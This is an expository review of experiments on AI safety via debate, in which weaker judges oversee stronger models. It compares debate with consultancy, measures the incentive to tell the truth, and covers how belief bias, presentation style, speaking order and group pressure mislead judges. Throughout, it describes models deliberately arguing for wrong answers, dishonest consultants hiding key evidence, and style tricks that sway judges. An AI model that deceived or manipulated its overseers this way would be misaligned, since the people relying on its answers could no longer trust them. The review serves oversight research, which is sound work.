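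Suppose the best argument for the right answer would make the judge 65% confident in it, while the best argument for the wrong answer would make the judge 60% confident in that answer. Under random consultancy, the judge sides with the consultant whichever answer the consultant is assigned, and so is right half the time. A consultant trained to be believed, and able to predict these figures, would choose the right answer every time, however small the truth's advantage. But if the figures were swapped, that consultant would always choose the wrong answer, while random consultancy would still give 50% accuracy.

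Much therefore depends on whether true arguments are more convincing than false ones when nobody argues against them. One researcher who replied to Roger saw no reason to assume so. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who read only one of them might accept it. In a debate, the judge would have to compare them. Roger agreed that debate will probably work better for very capable systems, but said only experiments can show when and on which tasks the difference begins to matter.

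Another respondent, who had worked on debate experiments, defended random assignment. He argued that starting every protocol from 50% makes it easier to see how much information each one gives the judge. He also thought that the fair comparison for open consultancy is a debate in which the model also chooses its answer.

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy in 2024 without the training step. From their existing consultancies, they kept only those in which the consultant was defending the answer it would have chosen itself. The judge's score then depends heavily on how often the consultant is right, so they also reported the judge's accuracy separately for cases where the consultant chose correctly and cases where it chose incorrectly.

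In a hypothetical consultancy, the AI is right 90% of the time and the judge agrees with it 95% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, so the judge's accuracy is 86%. In an open debate with the same AI, the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and rejects 40% of its wrong ones, for an accuracy of 85%. Consultancy scores one percentage point higher, even though its judge catches only 5% of the AI's mistakes and the debate's judge catches 40%.

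### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think judge accuracy is the wrong target when choosing a training method, because even OpenTrust, their protocol of always believing the AI system, scores well when models are mostly truthful.

They propose measuring the agent score difference (ASD), which is how much more reward a system earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question. In one run, the system argues for the true answer, and p(true) is the probability the judge then gives to that answer. In the other, it argues for the false answer, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to that one. Then:

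ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

If the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29, using natural logarithms. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations. This judge believes lies more often than not, so its verdicts would be a poor guide if the system lied. But telling the truth still gives the system a better chance of being believed. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1 and the ASD is zero.

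A positive ASD has a stronger effect on a system that follows its rewards more closely. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues model this with a number β, which is smaller for systems that respond more strongly. The chance that a system argues for the truth is e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β)). With an ASD of 0.29, this is about 57% if β is 1 and about 95% if β is 0.1.

In some protocols, ASD always rises and falls with the judge's own score. Suppose two copies of a model debate, both speaking at the same time in every round. Whichever copy the experimenter scores, the judge reads the same debate, because the other copy always defends the other answer. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8, the false answer gets 0.2, and the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.2, or about 1.39. The two measures also move together when the judge decides alone, ignoring whatever the system says. In consultancy, they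 can disagree, because the judge may be easily convinced of either answer.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the only judge. The debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. They separately prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a plausible wrong answer to each question. They calculated the results with Brier scores instead of logarithms to avoid infinite values. Their formula simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), so its maximum is 2.

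| Protocol | Average ASD |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Random consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate scored only 0.13 to 0.19 higher than a judge who heard no arguments. Most of the incentive to tell the truth came from the judge's own ability to do school mathematics. Consultancy scored much lower than the judge alone, so comparing debate only with consultancy would have made debate look far more useful than it was.

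The researchers suggest that asking the consultant questions made the judge easier to manipulate, since a single argument without questions did not have this effect. However, the consultants also had a different prompt, which told them that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct and that their only goal was to convince the judge. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this prompt from the effect of the questions.

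The lying systems were also models told to defend a wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues stress that all such results assume current models can imitate dishonesty reasonably well. A system that had learned in training to deceive the judge might tell more convincing lies, and p(false) would then be higher than in the experiment. Kenton and colleagues similarly worry that honesty training may have made the models in their own study worse at arguing for wrong answers.

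An average can also hide questions on which lying scores better than honesty. If the ASD is 1 on nine questions and −1 on the tenth, the average is 0.8, but a system that chooses its side separately for each question would lie on the tenth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest that future work report the worst values as well as the average, especially where a single harmful answer, such as a piece of vulnerable code, could be catastrophic.

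## How often judges reach the correct answer in experiments

Most debate experiments since 2022 have compared how often judges pick the correct answer with and without a debate. Debate has usually helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate has helped some judges and not others.

### Early experiments with human debaters

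Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first two experiments in 2022, with people as debaters and judges, using the QuALITY story questions. Each debater had one turn in *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and two turns in its sequel. Debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy in either experiment, according to Kenton and colleagues' review of earlier work.

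Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The judges knew almost nothing about the answers beforehand. In 91% of debates, they started by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The researchers also had GPT-4 play the debaters and the consultant, again with human judges.

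| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 84% | 78% to 89% |
| People, consultancy | 96 | 74% | 64% to 82% |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | 68% to 86% |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80% | 70% to 88% |

The intervals are rough calculations from the number of sessions. With human debaters, judges were correct ten percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy. If debate made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 4 times in 100 (p = 0.04), so this is moderate evidence that debate helps. The two groups also differed in other ways, since the researchers began the debates in February but didn't devise consultancy until June, and some debaters changed in between.

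With GPT-4, having an opponent made no measurable difference to how often judges were correct. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. As a consultant assigned the wrong answer, it fooled the judge 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. This made consultancy a harder baseline for debate to beat. GPT-4 was also a weak debater. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, and judges rated it worse than people at responding to an opponent.

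Judges got about 24 of the human debates wrong, and Michael and colleagues tagged each of these with one or more causes. In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater exploited the judge's false intuition. In 13%, the question or its answer key was faulty. Each debate accounts for about four percentage points, so these figures are rough. In consultancy, the most common problem, found in 52% of the wrong verdicts, was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

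Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Honest debaters would miss less evidence, while dishonest consultants would get better at hiding it. But dishonest debaters would improve too, and only an experiment could show which side's improvement affects the accuracy of debate more.

### More persuasive debaters

In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate QuALITY questions. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write several versions of each argument, often 16, and a second model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. This method doesn't use the answer key, so it favours convincing arguments whether or not they are true.

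| Judge | Alone, without the story | Random consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The human results come from 953 judgements by 21 judges on 47 questions. The evidence that debate beat consultancy was strong when people judged finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and weaker when they could question the debaters (p = 0.048). Asking questions didn't make them more accurate in debates. The language model's 76% also comes from 47 questions, so it is uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction. But debate also beat consultancy on a larger set of 400 questions.

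Human judges' confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right. When they judged debates from finished transcripts, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those confident verdicts were correct.

Khan and colleagues then compared 20 debaters of different strengths. The judge was more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, because persuasive debaters were especially good at defending the correct answer. In consultancy, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned to defend correct answers well, so choosing the most convincing argument mostly improved their defence of wrong ones.

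This supports the prediction of Michael and colleagues, but picking the best of 16 arguments applies milder pressure than training a model to win. The debaters had also received training that encourages honesty, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

### The same comparison on nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues tested whether these results extend beyond stories. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets and had Gemini 1.5 Pro play the debaters. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. Five sets, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, had no hidden material. The ninth used images that both the debaters and the judge could see. Four models served as judges, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

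Debate beat random consultancy on all the tasks. The comparison with a judge who answered alone was less favourable:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone, article hidden | Debate compared with the judge alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

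When the four judges could not see the article, debate helped all but the weakest. But all four did best when they could read it.

When nothing was hidden from the judges, the most relevant results are those for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the debaters, and Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate. Debate slightly helped one of the two relevant judges and did not clearly help the other. Even the slight benefit is uncertain, because the researchers made many comparisons, any of which could have shown a benefit by chance.

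The results were more encouraging when the AI system chose which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. When it chose wrongly, judges were much more likely to notice in open debate than in open consultancy. However, judges in open debate also accepted its correct answers slightly less often.

### What a hidden text contributes

When only the debaters can read the text, debate succeeds partly because they find evidence for the judge, who may need only the right quotation. This would explain why Khan and colleagues' judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote from the text, and why Kenton and colleagues' judges were even more accurate when they could read the whole article.

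An opponent also affects which evidence the judge sees. In the human sessions run by Michael and colleagues, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, even though debaters revealed less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8% for consultants). A dishonest consultant can quote at length and still leave out the line that matters, but in a debate the opponent has a reason to quote it.

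Kenton and colleagues objected in 2024 that experiments that hide a text from the judge do not test whether debate can make up for a difference in reasoning ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats the objection.

### When the judge can see everything

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues ran the most detailed test without hidden material, meaning that judges could read the whole problem and the proposer's solution. The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The main baseline was open consultancy, in which only the proposer speaks.

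They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger model as proposer and critic and a weaker one as judge:

| Debaters and judge | Task | Accuracy, consultancy | Accuracy, debate | Gain in macro-F1, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 80.5% | 87.9% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 80.8% | 91.7% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
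| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 69.7% | 80.7% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 81.9% | 83.1% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | 76.4% | 77.6% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges, and any benefit to the other two was too small to detect. For the first three, macro-F1 rose more than accuracy. Most of the solutions were correct, but macro-F1 gives the incorrect solutions as a group the same weight as the correct ones.

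The extra material in a debate doesn't seem to explain the gain. On the two Qwen pairs, the researchers gave the judge two independent consultants, each defending its own solution. Adding the second consultant made no clear difference to the larger judge's accuracy and reduced the smaller judge's.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted

Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer of the proposer's wrong solutions. With the larger Qwen pair, false acceptances fell from 16.0% of all verdicts to 8.7%, while false rejections stayed at about 3.5%. About 26% of the solutions were wrong, so the share of them that the judge accepted fell from roughly three-fifths to a third. With the Opus pair, the judge improved by 15.7 points but still accepted 47% of the wrong solutions, down from about 70%.

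The kind of error that debate reduces also depends on the baseline. When Opus 4.5 saw only the problem and the solution, 21.0% of its verdicts were false rejections and 16.0% were false acceptances. When it also read a one-sided defence from the proposer (consultancy), false rejections fell to 2.5% but false acceptances rose to 27.7%. In debate, the figures were 0.8% and 18.5%. For this judge, debate therefore mainly reduced false acceptances compared with consultancy, and false rejections compared with reading the solution alone.

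In an earlier experiment by the same team, debate seemed to greatly increase false acceptances. On BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, the false acceptance rate was 90% in debate and 30% when the judge saw only the solution. The researchers traced the difference to faulty problem descriptions and tests. For example, one problem asked for a series of dates that included both the start and end dates. From 1 to 10 January is ten days, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and when the judge accepted them, these counted as false acceptances because the programs failed the test. The team then had language models review all 1,140 problems, and the models flagged possible faults in 57%.

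### Why some judges benefited

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps a judge only if two conditions hold:

- The critic is better than the judge, working alone, at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.
- The judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

The debater models were better at checking answers than at producing them. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems, but were right 76% to 91% of the time when checking a solution. This was true of all five pairs, so it can't explain why debate helped only three.

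Judges benefited only in the three pairs where the critic's own macro-F1 was clearly higher than the judge's. In those pairs, a judge who heard from the critic scored within three points of the critic. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the gpt-oss critic scored slightly lower than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic scored only 0.7 points higher than its judge. On this evidence, a debate can make a judge about as good as the critic, but probably not much better.

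One programming problem shows how a good critic can help. The program receives two numbers, n and s, and must build a tree of n points whose branch sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists. A branch is a point and everything below it. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, because the top point's branch contains all three points and the other two branches contain one each. The proposer's program rejected only totals smaller than n, so it would try to build a three-point tree with a total of 3.

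Without a critic, the judge went back through the examples in the problem, added one easy case and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic said that the true minimum is 2n − 1, which gave the judge a small calculation to check instead of the whole program. The judge worked out this minimum for itself, tried the program with n = 3 and s = 3, and correctly rejected it.

In another debate, the gpt-oss judge ignored an equally useful objection. The proposer's program printed 4 when the input was 0, but the correct answer was 1. The critic pointed out that the program failed on this input, although it misstated the output as 0. The judge then wrote in a table of checks that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

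To see how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. These figures cover only verdicts that turned out to be correct:

| Judge | Checked when no critic spoke | Checked when a critic spoke |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% to 99% | 97% to 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% to 88% | 91% to 100% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98% to 100% | 100% |
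| gpt-oss-20B | 67% to 82% | 16% to 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% to 67% | 25% to 53% |

Each range covers a shorter and a longer version of the protocol. The two judges that didn't benefit from debate checked much less once a critic had spoken. No person has confirmed Claude's labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But a fall from 82% to 31% is probably too large for labelling errors alone to explain.

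A judge who checks an answer can still get it wrong. In one debate, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge from the larger Qwen pair rejected it. The judge claimed that one line would overwrite the wrong item in a list, but the line before it prevented that.

### Rebuttals made little difference

Elasky and colleagues also ran a shorter version in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the three pairs that benefited from debate, this worked as well as a full debate, and the judge reached the same verdict in both versions on 94% to 99% of the problems.

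Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one, and Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds. These results fit poorly with the original argument for debate, which relies on each side answering the other until they reach something the judge can check. A single criticism may have been enough because it often pointed to something small, such as one input to a program. Rebuttals might still matter on problems where the critic's first objection is as hard to check as the solution.

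None of these debaters had been trained to win debates, so they may also have used the later rounds badly. Elasky and colleagues stress that their result applies only to verdicts in debates between untrained debaters, and that rebuttals could still be useful in training.

### How far to trust the gains

How much a critic helps depends on how well the judge does without one. Elasky and colleagues reran the verdicts for the larger Qwen pair with a stronger judge, a simpler prompt, or both. In the original prompt, they had told the judge to be suspicious of the proposer's defence and to do its own checks.

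| Judge and prompt | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 (4.5 to 10.3) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 (0.8 to 5.8) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (−0.5 to 4.4) |

The score for debate hardly changed, while the score for consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.820. About half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that made the smaller judge worse at assessing a solution without a critic. Elasky and colleagues therefore treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pair. They didn't rerun the puzzle experiments with a simpler prompt, so the gains there might shrink too. But with the gpt-oss pair, simplifying the prompt lowered the scores in both debate and consultancy.

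The explanation for why some judges benefit is less certain than the gains, because it rests on only five pairs of critic and judge. The critic was better than the judge and the judge checked carefully in three pairs, and neither condition held in the other two. No pair met just one condition, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary. The three successful pairs were also the most capable overall. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis that fits their results, and they recommend measuring both conditions on a small set of problems with known answers before using debate elsewhere.

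Debate may still have helped the judges in the two failures, because the experiment could reliably detect only gains of more than about three points with the gpt-oss pair and five with the smaller Qwen pair.

### What a high accuracy figure means

People who judged Khan and colleagues' debates were right 88% of the time, while people who saw neither the story nor a debate were right 60% of the time, so debate was associated with a gain of 28 percentage points. The gain was only about one point for the gpt-oss judge, which was right 83% of the time after a debate and 82% when it was given only the proposer's side.

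The 28 points also combine help with finding the relevant passages and help with working out what they mean. Suppose a lawyer has to find out what a company knew about a faulty product, and the evidence is somewhere in a million emails. The lawyer can understand any email but can't read them all, so a debate that identified the right ones would solve most of the problem. The story experiments are encouraging for this use, although their debaters only had to search a short story.

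Suppose a mathematician has read every line of a ten-page proof and still can't tell whether it is correct. The debaters have no unread text to quote, so the 88% result is weak evidence about whether a debate would help. The open-text experiments are closer to this case. They suggest that a debate could help if the critic is better than the mathematician at spotting bad proofs and the mathematician can check the step the critic objects to.

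## How prior belief, style and group pressure mislead judges

Judges often have an opinion on the question before the debate begins, and they may keep it whatever the debaters say. They may also choose a side because of how a debater writes or who spoke first. Adding more judges can correct one person's mistake, but a group can also persuade a member who was right to change sides.

### Belief bias

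Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds true, without checking whether the conclusion follows. For example, someone might argue that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The argument sounds fine because roses are flowers, but the same reasoning would make mice flowers, since they also need water.

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might believe whatever they want to hear. If Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. A debate follows a single line of argument, so if Bob's case rests on a claim that Alice accepts but the judge doesn't, Bob may never defend it. Suppose Alice says that a herbal tea cures colds, and Bob cites a large trial in which it did nothing. Alice knows the trial was sound, so she disputes something else, and Bob has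 no reason to defend the trial. A judge who distrusts all medical trials will still believe that the tea works.

They suggested five remedies:

- Take a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges.
- Give more weight to better judges, whom researchers might identify with reasoning tests or by comparing their verdicts with the majority's.
- Change the instructions. In one earlier study, people scored higher on science tests when the questions asked about knowledge instead of belief.
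- Find out which questions people judge badly, and don't rely on debate for those.
- Train the judges.

They also expected skilled debaters to try to influence the judge's belief bias. This would help if the bias were easier to reduce than to strengthen, and do harm if it weren't.

Judges are sometimes right to rely on prior beliefs. A judge who knows some chemistry should doubt a debater who claims to have made gold in a kitchen oven, however good the argument sounds. To find out whether debate corrects false beliefs without damaging true ones, an experimenter needs some judges who start out right and others who start out wrong. The experiments with hidden stories help little here because their judges had few prior beliefs about the stories. Khan and colleagues attributed only 5% of the wrong verdicts in their debates to mistaken intuitions or prior beliefs, but the figure could be much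 higher for questions about vaccines or crime.

### People who started with a false belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues analysed 507 judgments by people recruited online. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have built supersonic aircraft or that they have not. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it paid for research into them and then decided they weren't viable.

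Participants also rated their confidence in the specific answer from 0 to 100. They then read a debate about it between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three short turns, and answered again. Another group took part in consultancies with an assigned answer. Each person judged only one session.

| Procedure | General belief at the start | People | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
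| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Accuracy rose by 16 percentage points with debate (p = 0.028) and did not rise with consultancy. But the people who read debates started below the 50% expected from random guessing. Their final score of 57.6% is modest, and in a group of 92 it could be above 50% by chance. People who started with a false general belief improved most, but they were still wrong more often than right.

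The low starting point probably inflates the gain. The other four groups in the experiment all started between 50% and 52%, and two of them also read a debate and answered the same question again before further discussion. When those two are combined with the low-starting group, accuracy among the 324 people rose from about 48% to 59%, so ten points is a better estimate of the gain than 16.

The direction in which people changed their minds is stronger evidence that debate helped. After debate, 19 of the 92 people switched to the correct answer and four switched away from it. If the same number had switched at random, about nine or ten would have abandoned a correct answer. After consultancy, 16 switched to the correct answer and 18 switched away.

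Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes beliefs about related questions. After a debate about the 1970s ban, for example, they asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, which is not clearly better than guessing. Because this final score is close to the 57.6% scored by people asked about the debated question, they suggest that the benefit carries over. But the true difference between those two scores could be more than ten points in either direction, so the comparison is weak evidence.

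The authors wrote the statements themselves, and no outside experts checked them. The questions were also simple and factual, so the results may not apply to debates that require long chains of reasoning.

### Model judges

The same debates helped some model judges and harmed others. These are the results for six models that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after debate |
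|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement by GPT-5.2 and the decline by Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so a debate gave them little new information and could still mislead them.

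The researchers imitated judges with prior beliefs by telling models to adopt a true or false general belief. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4's. When Claude was given a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% over the debate.

It is hard to tell whether a model that keeps a false answer is showing belief bias. Each model was instructed to answer from its assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model might keep a false answer because it is following the first instruction. A person with a false belief is not playing a part, so the model results are weak evidence of how stubborn people would be.

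### Contested claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong feelings. They recruited 34 judges whose views on COVID-19 matched the scientific consensus and 34 who were skeptical of it. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles to provide the answer key. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and judges could ask questions.

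| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |

Each procedure had 448 sessions, and the ten-point difference between the final scores was statistically significant. Among skeptical judges alone, the difference was about five points and could be due to chance.

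Both groups gained about seven points from debate. But they were almost equally accurate at the start, so the study is a weaker test of belief bias than it seems. Someone can trust scientists about masks in general and still not know how cloth compares with surgical material. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, however, a false general belief usually led people to the wrong specific answer.

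The judges' confidence is a better measure of how firmly they held a belief. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those less than 40% confident and only 33% of those more than 70% confident. Strongly held beliefs therefore seem harder to correct.

Judges in consultancy were often too easily persuaded. In 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, about half of the judges changed sides. In another 90 sessions where the judge started with the wrong answer and the consultant agreed with it, only 19% of the judges ended up with the right answer. An opponent can help in both situations by giving judges a reason to keep a correct answer or question a wrong one.

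Rahman and colleagues also gave model judges the demographic details and beliefs of their human participants. These models were right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters were also given the details, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without an assigned identity. The models that Carro and colleagues told to adopt beliefs did much worse. Carro and colleagues suggest that assigned beliefs may override a model's knowledge to a different extent in the two experiments. Because the results differ so much, testing a model that plays a skeptic is a poor substitute for testing a real skeptic.

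### Style

A debater can also gain an advantage from how it presents its case. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories, where the answer key is the name of the culprit. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then altered the presentation of one side's case, sometimes for the debater who was right and sometimes for the one who was wrong. The alterations targeted four weaknesses in human judgment:

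- **Anchoring:** giving too much weight to information that comes early.
- **Verbosity:** mistaking a long answer for a good one.
- **Fallacy oversight:** failing to notice bad logic.
- **Jargon:** taking technical language as a sign of expertise.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, altering a side's presentation raised its chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. A side that would otherwise win half the time would win about 59% of the time with the alteration. This would make the verdict a poorer guide to who was right.

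The estimates for the four kinds of alteration ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was individually statistically significant, so the experiment can't show which of them works. Verbosity had the highest estimate, but the differences between the four could be due to chance.

Before showing the debates to people, the researchers tested them on six model judges. They kept an altered debate only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. This selection makes sense for finding out whether people can be influenced at all, but the selected debates probably affected people more than a random sample would have. The 8.6 points are therefore also not an estimate of the effect of ordinary differences in style.

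The paper's title claims more than the experiment can support, because the experiment didn't test whether debate is worse than the alternatives. Nobody in the study judged a single adviser or read only the story. Jargon might have a larger effect when an adviser has no opponent to translate it into plain English. Liu and colleagues also altered only one side at a time. If both debaters wrote in the same impressive style, their advantages might cancel out. The debaters were told which styles to use, so the study couldn't show whether they would learn those styles in training.

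Recognising the alteration may give some protection. After reaching a verdict, participants said whether either side's presentation was biased. The 88 who correctly identified the altered side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. However, some participants may have rejected a side for other reasons and then called it biased.

People who mainly cited physical evidence for their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who mainly cited other things, such as motive. A checklist that directs judges to the physical evidence might therefore also help. But better judges may simply have noticed this evidence without being told, and motive may be the best clue in other stories. Liu and colleagues recommend testing such checklists before using them.

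### Speaking first or last

In the detective debates, judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But there were only four stories, and the correct side always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two. Some of the 22-point difference may therefore be due to the stories, for example because the first pair had more obvious culprits.

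An earlier experiment found an advantage for the second speaker. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro and colleagues had four models debate moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won much more often than chance would explain. The second speaker can answer what the first has just said and has the last word.

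The same case could win or lose depending on when the debater spoke, but these questions had no answer key, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage led to wrong verdicts. In about 85% of repeated debates, the judge also chose the same side of a question regardless of who argued for it. The paper attributes much of this to the judge's prior beliefs, though one side of a question may also have had better arguments.

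An experimenter can't correct for speaking order by always favouring the first or second speaker, because the two studies found opposite effects. A safer method is to have both debaters write each turn without seeing what the other is writing, then show the judge the same arguments in both orders. If the debaters take turns instead, swapping the text would put replies before the arguments they answer, so the experimenter has to hold a second debate with the other side speaking first.

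### Juries

Irving and colleagues listed a majority vote of several judges as their first remedy. Like repeating a debate, a vote makes the result more reliable only if the judges are usually right. If three independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 35% of the time. A vote strengthens whichever tendency most of the judges have, so judges who share a false belief can do worse together than one of them would alone.

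After the experiment, Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. They either counted the votes equally or gave more weight to those of confident judges.

| Method | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |
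| People discussing in small groups | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person discussing with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Weighted voting produced the highest accuracy, but most of the 19-point gain came from the debate. People who read a debate were individually right about 59% of the time, and a majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time. The vote therefore added only a few points. Weighting the votes by confidence corrected just two more groups out of 72, so it may not be better than counting them equally.

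Voting also did little for groups in which most members started with a false general belief. Their weighted votes were right 19% of the time before the debate and 44% afterwards, so they were still usually wrong.

Discussion among people made almost no difference to their accuracy. After reading a debate, 127 participants talked in small online groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Accuracy rose by three percentage points after discussion with two models that argued for opposite answers, but that could easily be chance.

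Discussion was more likely to harm panels of identical models. In a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, judges in the minority changed sides 25% of the time, and judges in the majority 8%. When the panel had to reach agreement, these rates were 54% and 5%, and its accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

Minority judges who were right also gave in to the majority more often than those who were wrong (26% compared with 18%), even though the judges who were right were more confident. The difference was no longer statistically significant when Carro and colleagues took both sides' confidence into account. They suggest that wrong answers may have been more persuasive in these panels, but it is safer to conclude that judges moved towards the majority whether or not it was right.

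Discussion worked better in mixed panels, which combined different models and gave them different personal backgrounds. In mixed panels of seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Since the researchers changed the models and the backgrounds together, we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not clearly improve final accuracy in any version.

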